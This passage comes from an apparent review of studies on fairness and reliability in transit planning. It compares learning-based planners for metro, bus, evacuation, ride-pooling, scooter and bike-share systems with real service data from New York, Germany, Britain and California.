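|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total demand | 62.7 | 43.2 | 35.7 | 26.1 |
| Gini, weights fall by half | 8.70 | 6.05 | 2.37 | 2.66 |
| Gini, weights fall by three quarters | 5.63 | 3.87 | 0.76 | 1.35 |
| Poorest group only | 16.41 | 11.07 | 11.57 | 8.80 |

The figures in the first column can't be compared directly, because the first row counts everyone's trips, the last counts one group's, and the Gini rows are weighted sums. The difference between 62.7 and 16.41 in Xi'an is therefore not the demand lost by helping the poorest group. Calculating that loss would require the total demand that each fair line serves, but Michailidis and colleagues give the results for each group only in a chart. The experiment shows that fairness reduced the total demand served, but not by how much.

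Scores in the same row use the same unit, so they can be compared. Deep learning beats the genetic algorithm in six of the eight comparisons but loses on both Gini rewards in Amsterdam. With the steeper weights, the genetic algorithm scores 78% higher, although it tried only 25,000 lines and deep learning tried 448,000. Deep learning therefore missed much better lines by that measure. One possible reason is that the team took the deep learning settings from an earlier study, which developed the method for Xi'an and mainly maximised demand. Anyone who used the deep learning lines to estimate what Amsterdam would give up for fairness could mistake the effects of a poor search for the effects of fairness.

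In the 2023 paper, Michailidis and colleagues judge every line by the share of demand it serves and by the Gini index of the five groups' shares, which runs from 0 if all groups do equally well to 0.8 if one group gets everything. Lines planned with the efficiency reward tended to serve the most demand but divide it less equally. They also tested an earlier reward meant to connect cheap and expensive areas, and their own fair rewards did better on the fairness goals they were designed for.

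### Access to opportunities in Montreal

The metro rewards count trips, not access to opportunities. Wang, Araldo and Chau (2025), in *Public Transport Network Design for Equality of Accessibility*, reward access directly. In their simplified version of Montreal, the four metro lines stay as they are, and the planner divides 72 bus stops among three bus lines with ten buses each. The access of a place is

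Σ max(0, 1 − *T*/30)

where *T* is the travel time in minutes to each school, hospital, shop or other destination, and the sum covers all of them. A school 6 minutes away adds 0.8, a hospital 24 minutes away adds 0.2, and anything more than 30 minutes away adds nothing. The planner moves one stop at a time from one line to another, and its reward is the change in access.

Wang and colleagues compared three rewards, based on access for all places, for the worst-off half or for the worst-off fifth. They had also tried maximin, but it gave poor results because the planner focused on remote and often uninhabited areas. A city map has many such areas, so maximin needs a rule about which places count.

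Each planner did 10–15% better than an hour-long random search on the measure it was trained on, and the average gain on the other measures was about 5%. The exception was the planner trained to improve access for the worst-off fifth, which did worse than random search on total access. It did reliably improve that group's access, beating both random search and a genetic algorithm over 100 versions of the city with different stop locations.

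These results show that total access and access for the worst-off places can conflict, but they are weak evidence of how much a real city would lose. The comparison is with a random search, which is not how real agencies design networks. The reward also gives every square the same weight, however many people live there, so the worst-off fifth of places may hold far less than a fifth of the population.

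The score also depends on which destinations it counts. These include schools, hospitals, banks, cinemas, restaurants and bars, all weighted equally. It leaves out jobs, so an office with 2,000 workers adds nothing. A planner could raise a district's score by bringing a street of bars within 15 minutes while the nearest hospital remained 40 minutes away.

*One Rule to Bring Them All* (2026), a study of bus routes, uses a cruder measure called algebraic connectivity, which reflects how hard a network is to split apart. A network designed for connectivity scored 0.96, while the alternative scored 0.77. The first network also had a more even number of links per stop. This may help when a road closes, but the number of links doesn't depend on whether a stop is beside an office district or a field.

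### Evacuating the Bay Area by bus

*Strategizing Equitable Transit Evacuations* (Tang, Wang and Delle Monache, 2024) gives the clearest measure of what a planner loses by adding a fairness term. It simulates bus evacuations during wildfires, landslides, floods and earthquakes in the San Francisco Bay Area. When a disaster strikes, the planner redirects the buses of 22 agencies from their scheduled positions at that moment to collect people from the affected districts and take them to shelters.

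One version of the planner minimises *T*, the total time people spend waiting and travelling. The other minimises *T*(1 + |*r*|), where *r* is the correlation between the number of people still waiting in a district and whether the regional transport commission lists it as an "equity priority community". If listed districts have, on average, as many people waiting as the others, *r* is 0 and the penalty disappears.

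| Strategy | Total time (million minutes) | Size of the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Learning, no equity penalty | 1.281 | 0.189 |
| Learning, with equity penalty | 1.395 | 0.102 |
| Go to the nearest district or shelter | 1.496 | 0.191 |
| Go to the district with most people waiting | 1.712 | 0.169 |
| Go to a random district or shelter | 6.437 | 0.156 |

The equity penalty raised total time by 9% and reduced the correlation by almost half. Some people waited as long as 100 minutes without the penalty, but few waited more than 50 with it. The planner with the penalty was still 7% faster than the rule of going to the nearest district, so an agency that relies on that rule could improve both speed and equity.

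The correlation is a weak measure of fairness. The random strategy scores better on it than the fastest planner, although its total time is five times as long. The penalty also ignores the sign of the correlation, so a plan that rescues the listed communities first can incur the same penalty as one that leaves them until last. Tang and colleagues describe their planner as giving these communities priority, but its reward encourages equal treatment.

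It is also unclear from the published figures whether the second planner was better even by its own formula. Applied to the averages in the table, the formula gives about 1.52 million minutes for the plan without the penalty and 1.54 million for the plan with it. This is only a rough check, because the program recalculates the penalty at every step of the evacuation. The waiting times don't settle the question either, because they are reported for all evacuees together rather than by community.

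### Ride-pooling in New York

A fairness term can also appear to cost nothing. In *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling*, Raman, Shah and Dickerson used New York taxi records to simulate shared cars that carry up to four passengers. They divided the city into ten neighbourhoods and compared four objectives:

- the number of requests served
- the drivers' total income
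- total income minus a penalty for unequal service rates between neighbourhoods
- total income minus a penalty for unequal incomes between drivers

With 50 drivers, the objective that penalised unequal driver incomes led to the largest share of requests being served, both in the whole city and in the worst-served neighbourhood. It did better than both the objective designed to make neighbourhoods equal and the one that only counted requests. With 200 drivers, the objective that only counted requests did best on both measures.

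Raman, Shah and Dickerson suggest that equal incomes lead drivers to accept shorter and cheaper trips, so each driver can complete more trips. With 200 drivers, there are not enough short trips for everyone, and this advantage disappears. If this explanation is right, the improvement may have come from serving fewer people who need long rides. A neighbourhood's service rate would not show this, because it counts short and long rides equally.

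With 50 drivers, the request-counting program served fewer requests than a program with a different aim. A perfect optimiser would have served at least as many, so the request-counting program had not found the best plan for its own objective. This is part of the reason fairness did not appear to reduce the number of requests served.

With 200 drivers, the penalty for unequal incomes reduced the spread but lowered drivers' incomes across the board. A variance penalty allows this because it measures only the spread of incomes. No other objective raised the lowest incomes above their level under the request-counting objective.

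### Scooters and bicycles

Tan, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *REALISM*, studied Chicago, where three scooter companies, Lime, Spin and Bird, each moved its own scooters around the city to maximise its own profit. In the simulation, a regulator gives each company a bonus or a fine based on how much it contributes to the city's goals. The companies' programs then learn to take these payments into account.

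Revenue in the table is the three companies' combined revenue minus the cost of moving scooters. "Demand met" is the average over the city's 77 areas. The equity score is 0 at best and falls as each area's ratio of trips to scooters moves away from the citywide ratio.

| Arrangement | Net revenue | Demand met | Equity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies maximise profit | $1.15 million | 89.1% | −49.7 |
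| Regulator pays bonuses and fines | $1.18 million | 90.1% | −16.3 |
| One program controls all scooters | $1.26 million | 93.3% | −12.5 |

The bonuses and fines improved equity and raised revenue by almost 3%. All three companies gained, probably because the payments gave them information about the whole city that they lacked when they planned separately. The last row supports this explanation, since full coordination did even better on every measure. Tan and colleagues consider central control impractical because the companies compete and do not want to share data.

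A blunter rule, which required each company to send half of its scooters to priority areas, cost the companies more. In Tan and colleagues' simulations, it reduced net revenue by 2.6% for Lime, 3.3% for Spin and 4.4% for Bird, and improved equity only slightly. How much revenue companies lose therefore depends on how the city pursues fairness, even if the city, the scooters and the goal stay the same.

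The equity score misses latent demand because the study treats recorded trips as total demand. If one area has 900 recorded trips and another has 100, splitting 1,000 scooters 900 to 100 gets a perfect score, even if the second area has few trips because it has never had many scooters.

Zhao and Luo (2026), in *Toward Equitable Low-Carbon Mobility*, try to deal with this problem when choosing sites for new bicycle stations. They argue that low ridership in poor neighbourhoods may reflect high prices or a lack of nearby stations, and that a program trained on past trips will keep sending stations elsewhere. Their program predicts demand at each possible site, and its training penalises differences in predicted demand per resident between richer and poorer areas. The program then ranks the sites by predicted demand plus a fixed bonus for areas with below-median incomes.

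In tests on New York and Seattle, Zhao and Luo report more accurate predictions and smaller differences by income, with no loss of overall efficiency. But accuracy can only be measured against recorded trips, and the paper itself argues that these understate what poor neighbourhoods need. A program that correctly predicted their latent demand would therefore look less accurate in this test. To measure that demand, someone would have to build the stations and see who uses them.

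*Fully Dynamic Rebalancing in Dockless Bike-Sharing Systems via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a program that moves bicycles around Cambridge, Massachusetts. The program greatly reduces the number of people who find no bicycle, but it leaves out fairness, which the paper lists as future work.

### What makes fairness cheap or expensive

Segregation can make fairness hard to achieve with a metro line, because the line can pass through only a few areas. Segregation should matter less for scooters, because a truck can take them to any part of the city.

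Spare capacity also helps. The Chicago simulation has 8,071 scooters, but the city recorded only about 5,200 trips a day, so many scooters must stand idle, and moving one to a poorly served area loses few trips. The ride-pooling simulation has no spare capacity, because even 200 drivers can serve only a small share of requests. But more capacity does not always favour a fairness term. In New York, the income penalty did best with 50 drivers and lost its advantage with 200.

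The effect of adding a fairness term depends on the starting plan. If the efficient plan is very unequal, the term has more to correct. In the Bay Area, the equity penalty reduced the correlation from 0.262 to 0.109 after earthquakes, but only from 0.144 to 0.118 after floods. If the starting plan wastes resources, a better plan can improve both efficiency and fairness, which seems to explain the gains without a trade-off in Chicago and New York.

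How much service is given up for fairness also depends on what the planner can change. In a study of electric car-sharing, Zhou and colleagues group users by how much energy their trips need and try to protect the group with long trips. When the objective includes fairness, the planner can spend less on cars and more on chargers, so that cars are ready for another long trip sooner. If the chargers were already in place and the budget spent, the planner could protect long trips only by turning down short ones.

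### Assumed demand and familiar tests

All these results depend on assumptions about who wants to travel. The evacuation study assumes that everyone in an affected district, including people with cars, needs a bus, and it spreads them evenly across the district. The New York and Chicago studies use only trips that people made, so they leave out latent demand. The Montreal study avoids this problem by measuring access instead of trips, but it can't show how many people would use the new buses.

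Researchers also tend to judge a plan by the measure they trained it on. The Bay Area planner trained on the correlation and then scored well on it, which shows only that the program can optimize its reward. The 2023 metro study is a partial exception, since its test index differs from the rewards. A stronger test would count how many jobs or clinics each group could reach on the fair metro lines, or how many stations a wheelchair user could enter. None of these experiments measures disability access.

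The simulated residents also rarely respond to the new service. In a real city, some people would change their route, sell a car or move house. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) models one of these responses, changing route. It simulates 200 commuters travelling to Amsterdam's central station, half from the west and half from the east, who learn the best metro route by trial and error.

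If all commuters knew the best route from the start, new lines would make the system faster and fairer. The gap in average travel cost between the two groups would fall from 27 before the North–South line opened in 2018 to 13.75 with the line, and to 4.52 with a further link that has not been built. But people may not learn at the same speed. Michailidis and colleagues cite research suggesting that richer people explore more, perhaps because a bad choice harms them less.

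When eastern commuters learned faster, western commuters ended up with longer journeys on the current network than the model of fully informed commuters predicts. With the extra link, some differences in learning speed also left the whole system permanently slower than it could have been. A planner that assumes everyone will find the best route would miss both effects. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that agencies could reduce them by providing better travel information or introducing new services in stages.

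Some planners now include travellers' responses during training. In *Dynamic multi-agent deep reinforcement learning-based pricing and incentivization approach* (2026), a public authority offers fare discounts between particular places, and simulated commuters react to them. The reward is the Gini index of travellers' benefits, measured as their savings in time and money compared with a baseline, so a large discount that nobody can use adds nothing to the reward. The study also evaluates the discounts on measures other than the Gini index.

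## Reliability in theory and simulation

Most of the fairness experiments measure who gets a ride or how far people can travel under a plan, but not whether the bus comes when it should. Two services can run the same number of buses and carry the same number of people, yet one can be much less reliable.

### Why uneven gaps lengthen the wait

Suppose six buses an hour serve a stop where passengers arrive at random. If the buses come ten minutes apart, the average wait is 5 minutes. If the gaps alternate between 2 and 18 minutes, the average wait rises to 8.2 minutes. The service rate is the same in both cases, as long as the buses have room for everyone.

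Munro (2024), in *Actual vs advertised wait times*, explains the increase by adding up everyone's waiting. During a gap of *H* minutes, *H* passengers arrive and wait *H*/2 minutes each on average, which makes *H*²/2 minutes in total. Dividing the total waiting by the number of passengers gives

mean wait = E[*H*²] / (2E[*H*])

where E stands for the average over all gaps. In the example, E[*H*²] is (4 + 324)/2 = 164, and 164/20 = 8.2. The formula also equals E[*H*]/2 + Var(*H*)/(2E[*H*]), where Var is the variance. The first part is the wait with perfectly even gaps, and the second is the extra wait that irregularity causes, here 3.2 minutes. It is large because nine passengers in ten arrive during an 18-minute gap. The bus that ends that gap also has nine times as many people to pick up as the next one.

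If gaps this uneven occurred in AlphaTransit's simulated morning, the extra 3.2 minutes would cost about 2.1 points, as much as 17 buses.

### What the usual measures leave out

*Excess wait* is the average wait minus the wait that the timetable implies. *Proportion of bus services running on time*, a measurement template from the UK Department for Transport, uses it for routes with more than five buses an hour. In the template's example, passengers wait an average of 6.19 minutes instead of 5, an excess of only 1.19, although two of the gaps between buses last 20 minutes. Because the measure is relative to the timetable, an agency can improve its result by scheduling fewer buses. If it cuts the route to four evenly spaced buses an hour, the excess falls to zero while the average wait rises to 7.5 minutes. Excess wait also leaves out slow journeys and passengers who can't board because the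 bus is full.

Some measures are based directly on long gaps. *A spatial algorithm for the analysis of transportation systems* (2020) uses the probability that a gap exceeds 15 minutes. If gaps alternate between 2 and 18 minutes, that probability is 50%, which understates the problem because 90% of passengers arrive during a long gap. *Computing Headway Bounds under Worst-Case Bunching in Fixed-Line Transit Systems* (2026) calculates the longest possible gap and argues that this may matter more than the average where people wait outdoors in extreme heat or cold.

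A *travel-time percentile* describes the whole trip. Someone who allows the 95th-percentile time will be late about one day in twenty, but the percentile doesn't show how late. A trip that takes 40 minutes on 19 days and three hours on the 20th has the same 95th percentile as one that always takes 40 minutes.

Missed connections matter most where buses are infrequent. On infrequent routes, the UK template counts a bus as on time if it is less than six minutes late. If the first bus is five minutes late, a passenger with four minutes to change to an hourly bus could miss it and arrive an hour late, even though both buses they rode counted as on time. Counting missed connections would include this delay, but not the time lost by a passenger who leaves an hour early every day to avoid it.

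### Why an average morning favours tight plans

Slack, such as an extra bus or recovery minutes at the end of a route, has little value to a planner that simulates one typical morning. *Applications of deep reinforcement learning to urban transit network design* (2025) sets out the standard network design problem with one driving time for each stretch of road. *Optimal route design of electric transit networks considering travel reliability* (Tong, Yan and colleagues, 2021) reports that most models rely on road lengths or average driving times.

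Suppose a round trip takes 50 minutes on average and the timetable promises a bus every ten minutes. Five buses seem to be enough. But the trip takes 40 minutes on half of all mornings and 60 on the other half. If *T* is the round-trip time and *b* the number of buses, the gap is

max(10, *T*/*b*)

because a bus that finishes early waits for its departure time. With five buses, the gap is 10 minutes on fast mornings and 12 on slow ones, so the fast mornings can't make up for the slow ones. A sixth bus would keep the gap at 10 on both and cut the average wait by half a minute. A planner that sees only the 50-minute average calculates a ten-minute gap either way. In AlphaTransit's reward, the sixth bus would cost 0.125 points and earn nothing. The result can be a plan with no margin for a bad day, like the one that left school buses in Louisville, Kentucky, running hours late in 2023.

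Simulating many mornings would give slack some value, but perhaps not enough. Suppose one plan carries 1,000 people on nine mornings out of ten and 400 on the tenth, while another carries 930 every morning. The first has the higher average, 940. A *tail-risk* objective that counts only the worst tenth of mornings favors the second, because 930 is more than 400. A *robust* objective protects the plan against every disruption within a range the agency has to set, and it doesn't require an estimate of how often bad mornings occur.

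### The price of slack in Nairobi

*Robust Transit Line Planning with Limited Public Data* (Adegbindin, Dietrich and Pender, 2026) tests a robust objective on a simulation of Nairobi's matatus, the minibuses that provide much of the city's public transport. The planner chooses which of 272 one-directional lines to run, whether each has a vehicle every 15 or 30 minutes, and how to divide up to 1,000 33-seat vehicles among them. Because there is no full record of where people travel, the paper estimates 45,000 trips an hour from population maps and the locations of places such as schools, markets and hospitals. The objective counts each unserved trip as 180 minutes, so it includes riders whom an average over served trips would leave out.

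The ordinary version of the planner assumes normal driving times. The robust version gives each line enough vehicles to keep its timetable even if the longest quarter of its stretches of road take 25% more time. Adegbindin and colleagues also tried fractions other than a quarter, then ran every plan through the same 500 scenarios, in which each stretch took up to 25% longer than normal.

| Plan | Demand served | Lines that miss their timetabled gap | Overload |
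|---|---|---|---|
| All 272 lines, every 30 minutes | 28.6% | 30.8% | 2,398 |
| Ordinary | 39.7% | 52.3% | 6,459 |
| Robust, a tenth of stretches slow | 39.5% | 25.0% | 1,841 |
| Robust, a quarter slow | 39.0% | 6.0% | 122 |
| Robust, half slow | 37.6% | 0% | About 0 |

Overload is the number of passengers per hour beyond capacity, added up over all stretches, so one person on a crowded trip can count several times.

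The ordinary plan served 11 percentage points more of the demand than running every line did, but it made late service much more common. The robust plan for a quarter of stretches removed most of the lateness and served only 0.7 points less than the ordinary plan, or about 328 fewer passengers an hour. It used 972 vehicles, against the ordinary plan's 973. On the 148 lines that both plans ran, it added vehicles to 67 and took them from seven. It also lengthened the gap between vehicles from 15 to 30 minutes on seven lines, and ran six fewer lines overall. Adegbindin and colleagues do not report which neighbourhoods had fewer lines, so the robust plan might remove some residents' only minibus.

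The test probably makes adding slack look somewhat more favorable than it is. A line counts as late even if it misses its gap by a few seconds. Every scenario is also slower than the ordinary planner assumed, by 12.5% on average, so part of the improvement comes from correcting an optimistic forecast. The simulation also draws a separate delay for each stretch, so delays on a long line tend to average out. A rainstorm that slowed every road at once would be a harder test, and the paper leaves such linked disruptions to later work.

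### Reliable routes under a cost limit

Tong and colleagues include reliability in the design of the routes themselves. They define a trip's reliability as the probability that it takes at most 1.6 times as long as the quickest drive and that the bus is not over capacity. They estimate this by simulating random driving times, red lights, boarding and changes of bus. The planner maximises average reliability, weighted by demand, while keeping the total cost within 10% of the cheapest network it can find.

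On the standard 15-stop test network, the new planner's routes scored 0.890 for reliability with 36 electric buses. A network from a 2015 paper scored 0.842 with the same number of buses, almost the same cost and slightly longer trips, so the new planner's extra reliability added almost nothing to the cost. A network that other researchers designed in 2013 for uncertain driving times scored slightly higher, 0.901, but needed 42 buses. The new planner had an advantage in these comparisons because it was the only one that had optimised this score.

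Reliability cost much more on a larger network based on the main roads of Zhengzhou, a city in central China. Going from 7 routes to 11 raised the score from 0.596 to 0.760, but it also increased the fleet from 122 buses to 190 and the operator's costs by 55%. The total cost hardly changed, but only because Tong and colleagues include the value of passengers' time in it. An agency with a fixed budget could not use passengers' time savings to cover its higher costs.

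The definition also mixes dependability with directness, so a bus that took the same long detour every day, exactly on schedule, could score as unreliable. In a five-stop example from the same paper, the quickest route overall gives 29% of travellers a 4-minute detour. The paper's preferred route gives 62.5% of them a 2-minute detour, but fewer people take more than twice the direct time. The preferred route may well be better, but travel times in the example do not vary from day to day.

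### Holding buses to even out the gaps

An agency can also deal with irregular service while the buses are running. *From Observation to Intervention* (Shen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) explains that buses tend to bunch if no one intervenes. A late bus finds more people at the next stop, takes longer to load them and falls further behind. The bus behind it finds fewer people and catches up. Agencies usually hold the second bus briefly at a stop. They once did this by building spare minutes into the timetable, but satellite tracking now lets them respond to the actual gaps between buses.

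Dong and Gayah (2026), in *Mitigating Bus Bunching with Reinforcement Learning Enhanced by Semantic Stop Embedding*, trained a program to decide how long to hold buses at stops in a simulation of Pennsylvania State University's campus shuttles. Whenever one of the five buses is ready to leave a stop, the program releases it or holds it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. The reward is higher when a bus is equally far from the buses ahead and behind, with points subtracted for bunching and a bonus for short holds. One version also receives a description of each stop, which a language model helped to prepare from data on demand and nearby buildings. The table gives the results for one of the two routes.

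| Method | Variation in gaps (seconds) | Bunching events in two hours | Average hold per stop (seconds) | Average wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No holding | 201.5 | 66.0 | 0 | 3.85 |
| Fixed rule | 189.2 | 31.5 | 12.2 | 3.38 |
| Learning, distances only | 140.2 | 8.0 | 32.4 | 2.92 |
| Learning, with stop descriptions | 128.7 | 9.7 | 25.1 | 2.57 |

The best program cut the average wait by a third, or 77 seconds, without adding a bus. But it held buses for an average of 25 seconds per stop, so a passenger whose bus stops three times along the way loses about as much time on board as they saved by waiting less. Someone riding further could end up with a longer journey, unless more even gaps between buses speed up boarding enough to compensate. Dong and Gayah compare the methods on waiting and holding but not on total journey time. The reward does not count passengers' time on a held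 bus, so an agency that trained on it could improve reliability while slowing down its long-distance riders.

A program learning by trial and error on real buses would annoy passengers long before it performed well. Shen and colleagues instead train theirs on ordinary location records from buses that were never held at a stop. Their method treats unusually slow drives between stops as holds, because a bus delayed by traffic reaches the next stop late, much as a held bus does. In a simulation of a 43-stop route in Chengdu, China, a program trained on less than half a month of records performed as well as one that had learned by trial and error.

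### When the target is badly defined

When reliability is a target, its definition matters. London partly succeeded in making its buses more reliable. Stops reports in *Are London's bus services really getting 'brighter'?* that excess waiting time halved around the early 2000s, and gives some of the credit to contracts with bonuses and penalties for bus companies. By 2015 the excess was typically about 1.1 minutes, according to Stops's memo *Bus speeds* (2015) for a passenger watchdog. But a slow bus doesn't increase excess waiting time if the next one is equally slow, and speed became a separate measure in London's performance reports only in 2015. The transport authority's focus on reliable journey times may also have made buses less safe. A London Assembly committee concluded that it was a major factor in their poor safety record.

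A worse flaw of some punctuality figures is that cancelling trains can raise them. Deutsche Bahn, the German state railway, calculates punctuality from "every performed train/bus run", so it doesn't count cancelled trains. If 60 of 100 trains are on time, punctuality is 60%. If the railway cancels ten of the late ones, punctuality rises to 67%, though nobody arrives any sooner. A program designed to maximise this figure could reach 100% by cancelling every train it predicted would be late.

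The German magazine SPIEGEL reported that people at the company had done something similar. According to Logan's *DB accused of cancelling delayed trains to improve punctuality stats*, internal messages indicated that staff had cancelled delayed long-distance trains to improve the figures, and employees said that two of these trains went on to their destinations empty. Deutsche Bahn denied that this was a general practice. It said that passengers on those two trains had alternatives, and that it also had to prevent delays to other trains. Even if it happened often, the effect on the annual figure would be limited. Counting all cancelled long-distance trains as late, based on the German transport ministry's cancellation rate in Logan's *4 percent of Deutsche Bahn trains cancelled in 2024*, would lower that year's long-distance punctuality from 62.5% to 60%.

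In Britain, the problem was that the official cancellation rate left out trains cancelled early. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), the rail regulator, defines the rate as a share of the trains in the timetable at 22:00 the previous evening. A train that the operator removes before then counts as neither planned nor cancelled. It also has no recorded stops, so the main punctuality measure leaves it out too. For four weeks in February and March 2023, the operator TransPennine Express had an official cancellation rate of 7.2%. Including the trains it had removed early for lack of crew, the rate was 23.8%, according to ORR's *Pre-cancellation issues continue* (2023).

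The crew shortage was real, and these figures don't show that the company removed trains early to protect its score. The rule itself was in dispute. Helfet (2024) explained in *Late Notice Pre-Cancellations*, a letter to a passenger group, that ORR thought any train advertised as cancelled should count as a cancellation. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, and some others argued that a train cancelled before 22:00 had never been part of the day's plan. Some operators recorded such trains as cancellations and others left them out, so their published rates were not comparable.

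The 22:00 rule still applies, but ORR's *Passenger rail performance* (2026) also gives an adjusted rate that includes trains removed early because of crew or vehicle shortages. For January to March 2026, both rates were 3.2%.

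## What data from running services show

Data from running services can show that people in one neighbourhood wait longer than people in another, but unlike the simulations, they rarely isolate the effect of the reward. Companies rarely publish what their software maximises, and density, income, drivers' choices, local rules and safety can all produce the same gap.

### Empty and full bicycle stations in New York

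Citi Bike, which Lyft operates, is the largest bike-share system in the United States. Riders take a bicycle from one station and return it to another, so they can't start a trip at an empty station or end one at a full one. For *Riding Forward* (2023), the New York City Comptroller's staff recorded the state of the stations every 15 minutes throughout June and July 2023.

The average station was empty or full 9% of the time in peak hours. The figure was 5% in Manhattan below 59th Street and more than 20% in neighbourhoods such as Sunset Park in Brooklyn and Fordham in the Bronx. Outages typically lasted 22 minutes in that part of Manhattan and more than three hours in Sunset Park. In the Bronx, 52% of stations had at least one outage of more than eight hours, compared with 14% in Manhattan below 59th Street.

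The areas with poor service had larger shares of Black, Latino and low-income residents than the service area as a whole. But the comptroller did not adjust for distance from the centre, and most of the bad stations were at the outer edges of the system. Location can matter far more than income. *Transit for All* (2025) scored access to public transport from new bike stations in New York. Among neighbourhoods with medium-high incomes, the average score was over 100 times higher in Manhattan than in Brooklyn.

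Part of Citi Bike's target is public because the operator has a contract with the city. The contract sets a citywide 98% standard for keeping stations from being completely empty or full between 8am and 8pm on weekdays. With about 1,800 stations, 36 could be out of use all day without breaking a 98% standard, even if they were all in one district. The comptroller recommended separate standards for each borough or for smaller areas.

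The citywide standard probably didn't cause the gap, though, because the city rarely if ever fined anyone for missing it. The comptroller found that about 11,600 outages in a two-month period were long enough for a fine, and the fines would have totaled $812,000. The gap seems more likely to come from staff moving each bicycle less often (only 26 times in 2022, compared with more than 100 times a year from 2014 to 2019) and from broken bicycles, since a typical Bronx station had twice as many as stations elsewhere.

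Lyft told News 12 that a larger service area and unprecedented ridership had brought new challenges. It attributed the drop in staff moves to Bike Angels, which rewards riders for moving bicycles. C.J. Robinson, whose analysis of station data supports the comptroller's findings, says the scheme moves bicycles from low-demand to high-demand stations. If so, it would do little for a quiet station at the edge of the service area.

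The gap also exists partly because Citi Bike expanded into areas it had not served. UPGo's *Bridging the boroughs*, a study of an earlier, smaller network, found that more than three quarters of New Yorkers had no access to bike-sharing. Median household income was $90,400 inside the service area and $54,700 outside it. Lyft then doubled the number of stations between 2018 and 2021 and added neighbourhoods in the Bronx, Queens and Brooklyn. A station that fails a fifth of the time is still better than no station, but the audit compares that station's users with people in Manhattan and leaves out everyone who has no station.

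Zhou and colleagues summarise studies in which disadvantaged neighbourhoods had infrastructure such as stations but still got worse service, because of prices, limited access to digital technology or the way the operator distributed its vehicles.

### How missing trips hide demand

The comptroller argues that the shortage of bicycles and docks has held ridership down. If so, bike-share could enter a feedback loop in which poor service leads people to stop trying to use it, the records then show low demand, and a planner that relies on those records allocates even less service.

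Suppose that in each of two districts, 100 people a day would hire a bicycle if they could count on finding one. The operator starts by putting 60 of its 100 bicycles in the first district and 40 in the second. In the first district, people find a bicycle 60% of the time, and only 60 of the 100 still look for one, so the district records 36 trips a day. In the second, 40 people look and 40% of them find one, which makes 16 trips. Each month, the planner divides the bicycles in proportion to the trips recorded in each district the month before.

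| Month | Bicycles in each district | Recorded daily trips | Total trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 and 40 | 36 and 16 | 52 |
| 2 | 69 and 31 | 48 and 10 | 58 |
| 3 | 83 and 17 | 69 and 3 | 72 |
| 4 | 96 and 4 | 92 and 0 | 92 |

By the fourth month the second district has almost no service, although as many people want to ride there as in the first district. Total ridership has risen every month, so an agency that watched only the total would think the system was improving.

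A simple correction is to divide each district's trips by the share of time that people could find a bicycle. In the first month, this turns 36 trips into 60 and 16 trips into 40. It accounts for people who looked and found nothing, but not for those who had stopped looking. A planner using the corrected figures would keep the 60–40 split, so the second district would stop losing bicycles but would never catch up. The operator could discover that demand is equal only by surveying residents or by supplying the second district generously for a while.

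Even with perfect knowledge of demand, a reward based on total trips could leave some districts without bicycles. In this example, putting every bicycle in one district produces 100 trips, while an equal split produces 50, because people use a service they can depend on. Better demand data would therefore need to be combined with a floor or a fairness term.

Researchers have documented parts of this loop, but there is little evidence for the whole of it. *Mitigating Spatial Disparity in Urban Prediction Using Residual-Aware Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* (2025) tests forecasts on four months of recorded ride-hailing trips in Chicago and warns that unfair predictions could worsen the city's segregation, but it does not track what happens after a company uses such a forecast. Zhao and Luo's bicycle-station program, which is meant to account for hidden demand in poorer areas, has been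 tested only against recorded trips.

The closest evidence comes from power cuts in Tallahassee, Florida, after Hurricane Michael in 2018, where residents relied heavily on repair requests to report a power cut. *Uncertainty-aware Predict-Then-Optimize Framework for Equitable Post-Disaster Power Restoration* (2025) reports that areas that sent ten or fewer requests had power cuts 34% longer than areas that sent more. Power cuts also tended to be longer where incomes were lower, with a correlation of −0.61. Both patterns would be expected if crews followed the requests and poorer residents sent fewer of them. But these comparisons don't control for other factors. An area with few homes, for example, would send few requests and might also be repaired late for other reasons.

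### Wheelchair-accessible rides

Ride-hailing data are better in that the app records a request even if no car comes. California's utilities regulator, the CPUC, runs a programme that collects ten cents on every ride-hailing trip to pay for wheelchair-accessible service, and a 2025 law extends it until 2032. The *2024 Annual Benchmark Report* (Jew, Thoron and Huneycutt, 2025) analyses the companies' data for July 2023 to June 2024, when passengers requested accessible vehicles 152,159 times.

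Only 60% of those requests ended in a completed trip, compared with 96% for other rides. In 14% of cases no driver was available or willing, and passengers cancelled another 25%, some presumably because they had waited too long. People who did get an accessible vehicle also waited longer, by an average of 15 minutes in Los Angeles County and 8 minutes in San Francisco in 2022.

The comparison does not adjust for where or when people asked for a ride. Location matters, since the completion rate for accessible vehicles was 83% in San Francisco and 66% in Los Angeles County. A company could miss the problem by looking only at its overall service rate. If one request in a thousand were for an accessible vehicle, a completion rate of 60% for those requests would lower the overall rate from 96% to 95.96%.

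Trends over time are harder to interpret because the reporting rules changed. The completion rate was 19% when the programme began in 2019, peaked at 76% in 2022 and then fell to 60%. Until mid-2023 the companies reported only on counties where they were asking for money from the programme, but they must now report on every county. Some of the fall may therefore come from adding places where service was already poor. The wider reporting may also explain part of the rise in completed trips, from 37,879 to 91,056 in a year.

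The cause of the gap is in dispute. Jew and colleagues put the companies' average cost at $158 per accessible trip, so a program that maximised profit would have little reason to offer one. The Congressional Research Service's *Applying the Americans with Disabilities Act to Ridesharing Companies* (2026) notes that Uber and Lyft have largely offered accessible vehicles only where local rules require or reward them, or where a partner helps to pay. Wheelchair users have sued to change this, but the companies won all three trials the report found. One court held that wheelchair users lacked rides because few drivers with accessible vehicles wanted to work for the companies, not because of company policy. In Lowell v. Lyft, which concerned places outside the nine cities where Lyft offers accessible vehicles, the trial court found that the plaintiffs' proposals were unlikely to produce an effective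 service, according to the appeal opinion on FindLaw.

However, New York's experience suggests that the supply of drivers is not fixed. For *Left Behind* (2018), New York Lawyers for the Public Interest tested Uber and Lyft with paired requests, one for an accessible vehicle and one for an ordinary car. No accessible vehicle was available 70% of the time, and the testers could not find one at either of the city's two major airports. The city now requires companies to provide 80% of accessible rides within 10 minutes and 90% within 15. *FHV Accessibility and Central Dispatcher Wait Times* (Liu, 2024) shows how service changed.

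| Measure | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's accessible rides that arrived within 10 minutes | 63.7% | 87.8% |
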